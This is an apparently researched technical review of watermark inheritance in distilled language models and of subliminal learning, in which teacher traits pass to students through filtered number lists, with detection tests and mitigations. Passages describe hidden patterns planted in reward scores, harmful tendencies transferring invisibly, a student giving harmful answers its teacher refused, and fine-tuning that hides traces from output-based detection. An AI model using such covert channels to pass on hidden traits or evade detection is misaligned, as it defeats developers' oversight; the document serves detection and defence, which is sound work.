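Gu and colleagues trained their students entirely on marked text. If only part of the training data is marked, the trace can be too weak for an ordinary detector to find in a few replies. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* introduced a more sensitive test in 2024. With access to the student's weights, it works like this:

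1. The tester takes watermarked text from the teacher, ideally the text that the student may have trained on, and feeds it into the student.
2. At each position, the tester records the token that the student considers most likely to come next.
3. The key and the preceding tokens of the text determine whether that predicted token is green.
4. The tester scores each combination of context and predicted token only once, and skips any context that has already occurred earlier in the same passage.
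5. The tester compares the number of green predictions with the number expected by chance.

The test counts how many of the student's predictions are green. It leaves out the tokens in the text itself because most of them are already green. If the student wasn't trained on watermarked text, its training contained no information about which tokens the key makes green, so the proportion of green predictions should be about the same as the proportion of green tokens in the vocabulary.

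A tester who can only send prompts scores the student's replies instead. To reduce noise, the tester counts only contexts that also occur in the teacher's watermarked text and leaves out any that appear in the prompt.

If γ is the green share of the vocabulary and s is the green share among N scored tokens, the excess in standard errors is

z = (s − γ) × √N / √(γ(1 − γ)).

If half the vocabulary is green and 51% of the student's predictions are green, a test on 100,000 tokens gives z = 6.3. A clean model would score that high about once in 8 billion tests. With 2,500 tokens, the same 51% gives z = 1.0, which a clean model would reach 16% of the time. The tester needs about 25,000 tokens for an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 51% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

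### How repeats and biased keys cause false alarms

The formula assumes that every scored token is new evidence. Suppose a clean model's predictions cover 2,500 different combinations of context and token, of which 51% are green, an unremarkable result. If each combination occurs 40 times and the tester counts every occurrence, the total is 100,000 tokens and z rises to 6.3, which would lead the tester to accuse an innocent developer with great confidence.

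Copying causes a second error. A watermarked prompt contains many green tokens, and a model that repeats phrases from it repeats those tokens too. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* measured this effect on models that had never trained on watermarked text, for which a valid test should give an average p-value of about 0.5. Counting each combination once but ignoring copying gave an average below 10⁻³⁰ when the tester could only send prompts, and 0.053 when the tester had access to the weights. Skipping contexts the model had already seen raised these averages to 0.42 and 0.46.

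The key may also favour common phrases by accident. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives the example of a key under which 50.5% of tokens in ordinary text are green. This bias hardly matters in a short text, but over a million tokens it gives z = 10. The researchers guarded against it by trying 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts of 800 characters each and keeping the key whose p-values looked most random. But those texts total only about 20,000 tokens, too few to rule out a bias of half a percentage point. A safer check is to run the whole test on several models that can't have seen the watermarked text.

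The test doesn't work for some watermarks. WaterMax generates several drafts and keeps the one with the most green tokens. In that draft the natural next token is green unusually often, so any model that predicts well will appear to have inherited the watermark. A clean model got a p-value of 10⁻⁶ on WaterMax text, compared with 0.76 and 0.93 on text from two versions of KGW.

### How much marked text leaves a trace

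In the main experiment of *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, the researchers trained a student model, Llama 1 7B, on 100,000 instruction-answer pairs from Llama 2 Chat 7B, about 14 million tokens in total. They varied how many pairs carried a KGW watermark, which used δ = 3, a hash of two tokens and a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary.

| Access to the student | Text used in the test | Marked share of training data | p-value |
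|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The student's own training text | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Prompts only | The student's own training text | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | New text from the same teacher | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Prompts only | New text from the same teacher | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The prompt-only tests scored 600,000 tokens, which takes roughly 10,000 requests. Knowing the training text helped more than having the weights. A provider that stores its replies may not know which of them a competitor used, but partial knowledge still helps. When 5% of the training data was marked and only 5% of the tested text had been used in training, the p-value with access to the weights was about 10⁻¹⁶.

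The watermark's trace also gets stronger as the student fits its training text more closely. When all the training data was watermarked, the p-value from a test on 10,000 tokens fell from about 10⁻²¹ after one training pass to 10⁻³⁵ after four. The trace is much weaker on unfamiliar material. A student trained on English text gave p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but only between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁸ in four other languages.

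A clear trace of the watermark doesn't necessarily mean the student performs worse. Averaged over GSM8K, HumanEval and two trivia tests, the student trained only on watermarked answers scored 15.7%, and the one trained only on unmarked answers scored 15.8%. On MMLU, the first student scored 31.0% and the second 33.6%, but a student with half its data marked scored 35.0%, so scores didn't fall steadily as the share of marked data rose. These results are useful evidence about KGW, which the TextSeal distillation experiment didn't cover, but they come from only one weak student per condition.

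### TextSeal's trace in reasoning models

Sander and colleagues ran the weights-based test on the maths students from their TextSeal experiment, feeding each student the traces it had trained on. Removing repeats left 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens for each watermark. TextSeal, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text all left a clear signal in the students, although their hashes covered three tokens. With equal amounts of training data, Gumbel-max left the strongest signal.

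For TextSeal, the p-value was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ when every token counted equally and 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when uncertain positions counted more. Those positions hold most of the signal, as they do for SWEET's detector for code. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses the same idea in a test for models that accept only prompts. Sander and colleagues chose this weighting as the best of eight, so the second figure slightly overstates the evidence, but the unweighted result is already decisive.

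These p-values are tiny because of the number of tokens tested rather than a strong preference. If half the vocabulary were green, a text with less than 51% green tokens would give the same unweighted p-value at that length. Sander and colleagues also had the exact training traces and the students' weights, while a company that suspects a competitor of training on its model's outputs may have neither.

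### Testing without the weights

When the tester can only send prompts, counting green tokens works poorly for longer hashes, because the same contexts have to recur in the student's replies. Chang and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need exact repeats. It relies on the gradient of a text, which is the small change to a model's weights that would make the model more likely to write it. The steps are:

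1. The tester collects the suspect's answers to 1,900 new questions.
2. The teacher answers a separate set of questions under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that nobody has used.
3. A third model, the probe, turns each collection of answers into an average gradient.
4. The tester removes the directions that gradients from 43 unrelated models have in common, since these reflect the task and general writing style.
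5. The tester measures how closely the suspect's remaining gradient points in the same direction as each key's, and ranks the keys.

If the suspect model never trained on the watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 keys. It would come first by chance in one test out of 1,000 on average, so the p-value can't go below 0.001. The ranking needs no assumption about how scores are distributed, and the spread of decoy scores reflects accidental biases in individual keys.

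Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students on TextSeal traces for each hash length, 50 for each of 24 models. The table shows the share of students they detected.

| Tokens hashed | Gradients, 1% false alarms | Token count, 1% false alarms | Gradients, 0.1% false alarms | Token count, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 52% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 78% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 65% | 7% | 45% | 1.3% |

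They conclude that the gradient method mostly misses students that failed to learn the task. That fits the smallest models, which solved under 2% of the GSM8K problems and rarely showed a trace of the watermark, but not Qwen3-8B-Base, which solved 87%. With three hashed tokens and 0.1% false alarms, the method detected only 24% of the students built on it, compared with 92% for the instruction-tuned version. The older test did much better in one case, catching 88% of the Gemma-2-2B students with one hashed token, while the gradient method caught 7%.

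The method needs a much larger share of watermarked training data than the 2024 test did. With a three-token hash, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of a student's 1,900 training traces were watermarked, and its detection rate exceeded 90% when 75% were. The two results don't conflict, because the 2024 student had far more training text and a two-token hash.

The test questions also have to resemble the training data. Chang and colleagues tested 100 student models trained on one collection of maths problems. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected 83% of them with questions from the same collection, 38% with another set of competition problems, 10% with GSM8K and 4% with programming questions.

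### Survival under further training

Developers often continue to train a model after distillation, which can make an inherited watermark harder to detect. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, a second round of training on human-written conversations raised the detection test's average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ when 10% of the original training data was watermarked. Gu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary web text removed the watermark from their students' output. They ran a standard detector on short passages, so a weaker trace may have remained in the weights.

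Chang and colleagues compared both kinds of access after further training on unmarked data. The table shows detection at a 1% false-alarm rate with three hashed tokens. The output test uses gradients, and the weights test uses the student's original training traces.

| Further training | Detected from output | Detected from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual maths | 4% | 100% |
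| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 93% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning can therefore hide the trace from anyone without access to the weights, while leaving most of it in them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, barely moved the weights in the direction associated with the key. Storing the weights at lower precision also left the trace intact, as long as the compression was mild enough to keep the model useful. Deliberate attempts to remove an inherited trace can also weaken it.

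### Traces without copied words

A student model can inherit a watermark without seeing any text the teacher wrote. In a common form of training, the student writes answers, a stronger teacher model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a pattern in those scores.

The researchers first chose a set of harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks, or for one of two standard ways to solve a programming problem. The evaluator scored each answer out of 100. For answers that scored at least 60, it added 5 points if the answer followed the chosen preference and subtracted 5 if the answer followed the alternative. The student saw only the final score.

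With one preference at a time, the students' correct answers followed it 6 to 65 percentage points more often than those of students trained on ordinary scores. With four preferences together, the increase was 8 to 15 points. To test a suspect model, Li and colleagues counted how often its correct answers matched the pattern and ranked that count against those of 100 reference models trained without the marked scores. All eight students trained on marked scores matched the pattern more often than every reference model, which gave each a p-value of 1/101, the lowest this test can give. None of 40 unrelated models crossed the threshold, but with so few controls the false alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

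The marked scores changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.1 points, so there is no sign of harm. The 2.1-point gain was on HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, and its standard deviation across four training runs was only 0.3 points, or about half a problem. Independently trained students would normally vary more, so the accuracy results are worth replicating. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened stylistic habits more than preferences between solution methods, which were almost unchanged after 1,024 steps.

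Other researchers mark the reasoning itself. In *ReasMark*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train the teacher to vary the length of its reasoning depending on certain words common in prompts on the chosen subject. A student that imitates the traces picks up the same difference, which the owner can check for by sending prompts and comparing lengths. They report that the method preserves the teacher's usefulness. Since the length of reasoning can affect accuracy, a tester should still measure accuracy separately on prompts that lead to shorter and longer reasoning. Ma and colleagues rewrite traces both to lower a student's accuracy and to leave a signature in the student that the owner can verify.

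### Finding out whether a model has seen the test

The same method can protect the benchmarks that measure harm. If a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, its score overstates its ability, which is called contamination. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a benchmark's owner have a watermarked model rephrase every question before release. To test a new model later, the benchmark's owner or the model's developer feeds the questions into the model and counts its green predictions. The developer can run this test without releasing the weights.

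In one example, an unfinished sentence about acceleration became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", with 73% green tokens. Three Llama models scored about the same on the original and watermarked versions of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and kept the same ranking even when 80% of tokens were green. On a sample of MMLU, the smallest model's score rose from 38% to 42%. It rose by a similar amount when the questions were rephrased without a watermark, so the new wording caused the increase.

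To test detection, they trained models with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, mixing the benchmarks into the training data a controlled number of times. When contamination had raised the ARC-Easy score by 5%, the p-value was about 10⁻³, compared with about 0.5 for clean models. At least in small models, the method therefore detects contamination at roughly the point where scores become misleading to compare. It can't help with benchmarks whose original questions are already public.

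They mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean. A p-value of 10⁻³ means that one clean model in 1,000 would score at least as high as the tested model. Someone who tests 1,000 models should therefore expect about one such result even if all of them are clean.

### What a positive result proves

A positive result from a valid test is strong evidence that text marked with the key influenced the student's training, but it doesn't show how that text got into the training data. The developer may have collected the teacher's replies on purpose, downloaded web pages where users had posted them, or paid annotators who used a chatbot without saying so.

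A watermark in a text does not prove that a particular model wrote it, because a student can inherit its teacher's watermark. Gu and colleagues trained a student on watermarked replies from Llama 2 Chat. In a test of harmful questions, Llama 2 Chat refused every request, but the student gave harmful answers to 71% of them, and those answers had a median p-value of 0.002 for the teacher's watermark. A third model trained on the student's answers could also inherit the watermark without being trained on any of the original teacher's text.

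The p-value depends partly on how many tokens the tester scored, so it doesn't measure how much marked text the student saw or whether that text did any damage.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, especially without access to the student's weights, because the watermarked share of the training data may have been too small to detect, or later fine-tuning may have hidden the trace.

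## Testing whether a teacher's traits pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists began to name the owl as their favourite animal. The trait often came from a system prompt, an instruction that an operator places before the conversation. Like a steering vector, a system prompt changes a model's output but not its weights, so a developer who trains on output from a prompted or steered model may pass on traits that are not apparent in the text.

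### From a favourite animal to a list of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
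4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the teacher's prompt.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces, and when the trait came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful tendencies also passed to students. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes this transfer as modest and diffuse, because the students became somewhat worse in general but did not acquire a specific harmful aim.

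The filtered lists don't seem to contain a message that a reader could find. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had other models inspect the data and put many examples into a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the trait. The trait also mostly didn't pass when teacher and student started from different base models. If the numbers contained an ordinary hint about owls, any capable student should have learned it.

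Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and using it as the teacher. The original model mentioned an owl in none of 300 replies to questions about animals, while the teacher mentioned one in every reply. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers did so in 55.6% of replies. They then trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers and repeated the process with each new student. The tenth student still mentioned owls in 21.1% of replies, an average relative decline of about 10% per generation after the first. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because more of the output survived the filter, so a typical teacher may pass on less.

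A teacher can pass on abilities as well as preferences through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was better than the student at counting letters in words, but the student was trained only on the teacher's answers to other instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose by 16.8 points in one setup and by 32.5 in another, where it reached 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. If steering damages a teacher's abilities, the teacher might pass on the damage in the same way, though this experiment tested only an improvement.

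### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δθ_T. Its outputs on any set of inputs then change by J Δθ_T, where J lists how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to match those outputs, its weights move by

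Δθ_S = η JᵀJ Δθ_T,

where η is the step size. To compare the two directions, we take the product of the two movements:

Δθ_T · Δθ_S = η |J Δθ_T|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher took a small training step towards preferring owls, the student's step also increases its preference for owls or leaves it unchanged, whatever inputs the student trained on.

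Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. It outputs the number a, and its preference for owls is a + b. Training raises both of the teacher's weights by 0.1, so its number rises by 0.1. The student learns to match that number by raising a, which also raises its preference for owls. If the teacher had raised only b, its number would have stayed the same and the student's weights would not have changed. If the student had a different base model, its preference for owls might be b − a, and copying the same number would reduce it.

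The theorem covers one small training step, whereas real students take thousands and can end up far from their starting weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

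Over 100 runs, the students read 55.3% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% by guessing. The direction that made the students copy the teacher was almost unrelated to the direction that improved digit reading, but the two aligned slightly on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight alignment from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students copied the meaningless outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the alignment caused the improvement in a small network, but language models may behave differently.

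The theorem also allows the transfer to be zero. A trait passes only if it affects the outputs that the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained small teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to copy only the teachers' answers about digits. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, but two convolutional networks (a common design for images) passed on almost none.

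The theorem as stated doesn't cover prompted or steered teachers because their weights haven't changed. It can easily be extended to steering, since adding the same vector at every position is equivalent to giving the layer an extra set of constant weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) accordingly treats a learned steering vector as a special case of fine-tuning. A system prompt has no such simple equivalent because its effect on every layer depends on the rest of the text.

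### Which tokens carry the trait

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model's tokens are linked by accident. A model represents many thousands of tokens with far fewer dimensions, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087". A student that learns to write "087" more often would then also become more likely to write "owl".

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this explanation when the trait is a preference for a particular digit. Replacing the digit's output weights with ones that had no overlap with its neighbours stopped the preference from passing to the student. But Schrodi and colleagues found that an animal preference still passed when they trained the student only on tokens without such links, so the links can't be the whole explanation. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that two tokens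 may be linked in the model's outputs without one causally influencing the other.

Schrodi and colleagues instead point to divergence tokens, which are the tokens where teachers with different traits would make different choices. After "412, 8", for example, a teacher that loves owls might be most likely to write "7" and one that loves cats "3", while at most other positions both would write the same token. Training only on divergence tokens preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was under a biased prompt than under a neutral one. In number lists from a teacher prompted to love owls, the five most affected tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in an average list.

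The evidence is mixed on whether the order of the numbers matters. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers among a teacher's replies, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Checking number frequencies may therefore reveal a problem in one model and miss it in another.

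### Teachers that are prompted or steered

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that a system prompt works largely like a steering vector. The researchers measured the average shift the prompt caused in the teacher's activations, then removed it while the teacher wrote its numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Across 16 animals, the traits that passed most strongly were those whose vectors worked best on the original model. For four animals, the vector had no effect on the model's stated preference, and students didn't acquire the preference.

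Morgulis and Hewitt compared steered and prompted teachers in four models, with nine animals and four random seeds per animal. Their controls were the original model and a student trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher. Steered teachers passed on their animal preferences in all four models, but prompted teachers did so clearly only in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering the teacher also made students more likely to produce whole false statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", although the probability stayed low.

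These were unusually strong interventions. Morgulis and Hewitt trained each vector to make the model produce the target phrase and used the highest strength at which the teacher still wrote proper number lists. An operator who uses the weakest effective strength will probably leave a weaker trace, but their results don't show how much weaker.

Hadley and Gultepe found that steered and prompted teachers both passed their traits to students in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but changed them in different ways. In students of steered teachers, the main change appeared at the layer where the teacher had been steered, in nearly the same direction as the steering. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match. This comparison is slightly biased against prompting, because the reference vector came from requests to talk about an animal, not from the system prompt. In a second test that avoids this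 problem, they froze the model and trained a single vector on the number lists, which reproduced the trait from steered data but not from prompted data. A single vector therefore describes steered teachers well, but prompted teachers only in some models.

The two groups also disagree with Nief and colleagues, who saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe's prompted Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 lists, three times as many as Nief and colleagues, and tuned their training settings. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the training was too short or poorly tuned.

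Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. A setting called the rank limits how complex the add-on can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Their conclusion that transfer is an artefact of LoRA is too strong, because Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer from steered teachers while training all the weights, and Tang and colleagues did so in Pythia with fine-tuned teachers.

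### The prompt used in the test

Nief and colleagues also varied the student's system prompt during training and testing. The table shows, for one LoRA rank, how often students of a teacher that preferred wolves named the wolf. The original model named it 8.9% of the time.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
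| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student could therefore appear almost completely obsessed with wolves or entirely normal depending on one line of text. Vo and colleagues found that such a trait may remain even when a student's answers don't show it. Without the default prompt, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every question. Adding a student's average shift to the original model made it mention owls even with no system prompt.

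### Students built on a different model

Tang and colleagues tested what a teacher and student must share for a preference to transfer. They used models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. For each student, they trained a matched control on numbers generated by the same base model without the preference. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in those students' probability of naming that animal.

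| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia with 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

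Shared initial weights are therefore not necessary, but they help a great deal. The last column makes the weaker pairs look better than they are because it leaves out the students that learned nothing. In the bottom row, 774 students beat every control, whereas chance alone would rarely produce more than 229. The strongest transfers between Pythia models often required training for so long that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

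Larger models show the same gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama 3.1 student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds gave similar results. In *Beyond Owls*, the letter-counting skill didn't transfer to a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

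Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, perhaps because prose can carry subtle hints that a filter misses. They also pass more easily when the student learns from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of this transfer was direct, because the training included the teacher's probabilities for animal names even where the text mentioned no animals. In a related test on small Pythia models, leaving those names out of the training sharply reduced the transfer.

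### Can a developer block the transfer?

Checking the text for signs of the trait doesn't stop the trait from passing to the student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences, and students learned from the paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the teacher's preference.

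Liminal training instead adds a penalty during the student's training that keeps its outputs close to those of the original model at first, then fades away. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduced the transfer of traits while preserving much of what the student was meant to learn. Rewording the prompts in the training data often failed, and freezing the model's early layers helped only partly and made the intended task harder to learn. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, however, liminal training lowered the students' accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%, so it mostly delayed the transfer. A developer who relies on it should test the student at the end of training.

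*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. The paper reports that STIFLE identified and prevented transfer without harming performance on the intended task. How well other methods for inspecting the data work depends on how the teacher got its trait. Hadley and Gultepe partly recovered a steering vector from the training gradients of the original model, but could not recover a trait that came from a prompt. The text-based search in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* was much less reliable for steered teachers.

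The simplest protection is to know where the training text came from. Developers who control the teacher can switch off the steering vector or remove the system prompt before generating the text. Those who buy or collect text from elsewhere can choose a student from a different model family, which weakens the transfer but doesn't guarantee safety.

### How this differs from an inherited watermark

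Subliminal learning resembles inheriting a watermark, although the two differ greatly in practice. In both cases, a student learns a pattern that a human reader can't see, and the pattern depends on positions where the teacher could plausibly have chosen more than one token.

| | Inherited watermark | Subliminal trait |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pattern | The operator's secret key | A side effect of the teacher's trait |
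| What the tester needs | The key and enough tokens | Suitable questions and control students |
| Different base model | Can still pass | Usually much weaker or absent |
| Change in the student | Many small preferences between words | Different preferences, abilities or harmful tendencies |

A watermark could pass from Llama 2 to Llama 1 because the tokens it favours don't depend on the teacher's weights. A subliminal trait does depend on them, through accidental connections that a student with other weights may not share. In an experiment that supports this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights, then made both teacher and student from the noisy copy. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

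A watermark's pattern is unrelated to any trait, so there is little reason to expect it to change what a student model likes or values. A steering vector applied to the teacher may change the student's preferences even when the operator has filtered every visible sign of it from the training data. A clean result in a watermark test is therefore no evidence about whether the student has inherited the teacher's traits.

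### A test for inherited traits

The following procedure tests whether a system prompt or steering vector affects later students:

1. Write the questions before training anything. They should have no connection with the training data, and they should cover related traits too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences for similar animals, cities or colours tend to rise along with the one the teacher has. Add the accuracy and calibration tests that matter for the student's intended use.
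2. Generate two sets of text from the same teacher and the same requests, one with the intervention and one without. For a prompted teacher, the second set should use a neutral system prompt.
3. Apply the same filter to both, report how much it removes, and keep equal amounts. Two of the eight teachers that Vo and colleagues examined lost more than 97% of their output to the filter, which can leave a student too little to learn from.
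4. Train students on each set from the base model that the developer plans to use. If that model differs from the teacher, also train a pair from the teacher's own base model, where a trait is easiest to detect.
5. Repeat the whole process, including the generation of the text, with several seeds. Nief and colleagues used six and found that the seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training.
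6. Ask the questions with the system prompt from training, with no prompt, and with the one that users will encounter.
7. Include a trait known to pass, such as a love of cats in Qwen2.5-7B, to confirm that the test can detect one.

The number of students matters more than the number of answers. With 5,000 independent answers, the rate for a single student has a margin of error of at most 1.4 percentage points, but this doesn't show how another student would have turned out. With three students in each group, every student of the altered teacher would show the trait more than every control by chance 5% of the time. With five in each group, this would happen 0.4% of the time.

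With a steered teacher, the tester also knows the vector and can check whether the student's activations have moved in its direction. This check needs the control students too. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, even students of a neutral teacher had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the trait vectors, so a small positive similarity is not evidence of transfer. A clear shift without any change in behaviour is a reason to test more prompts before releasing the student.
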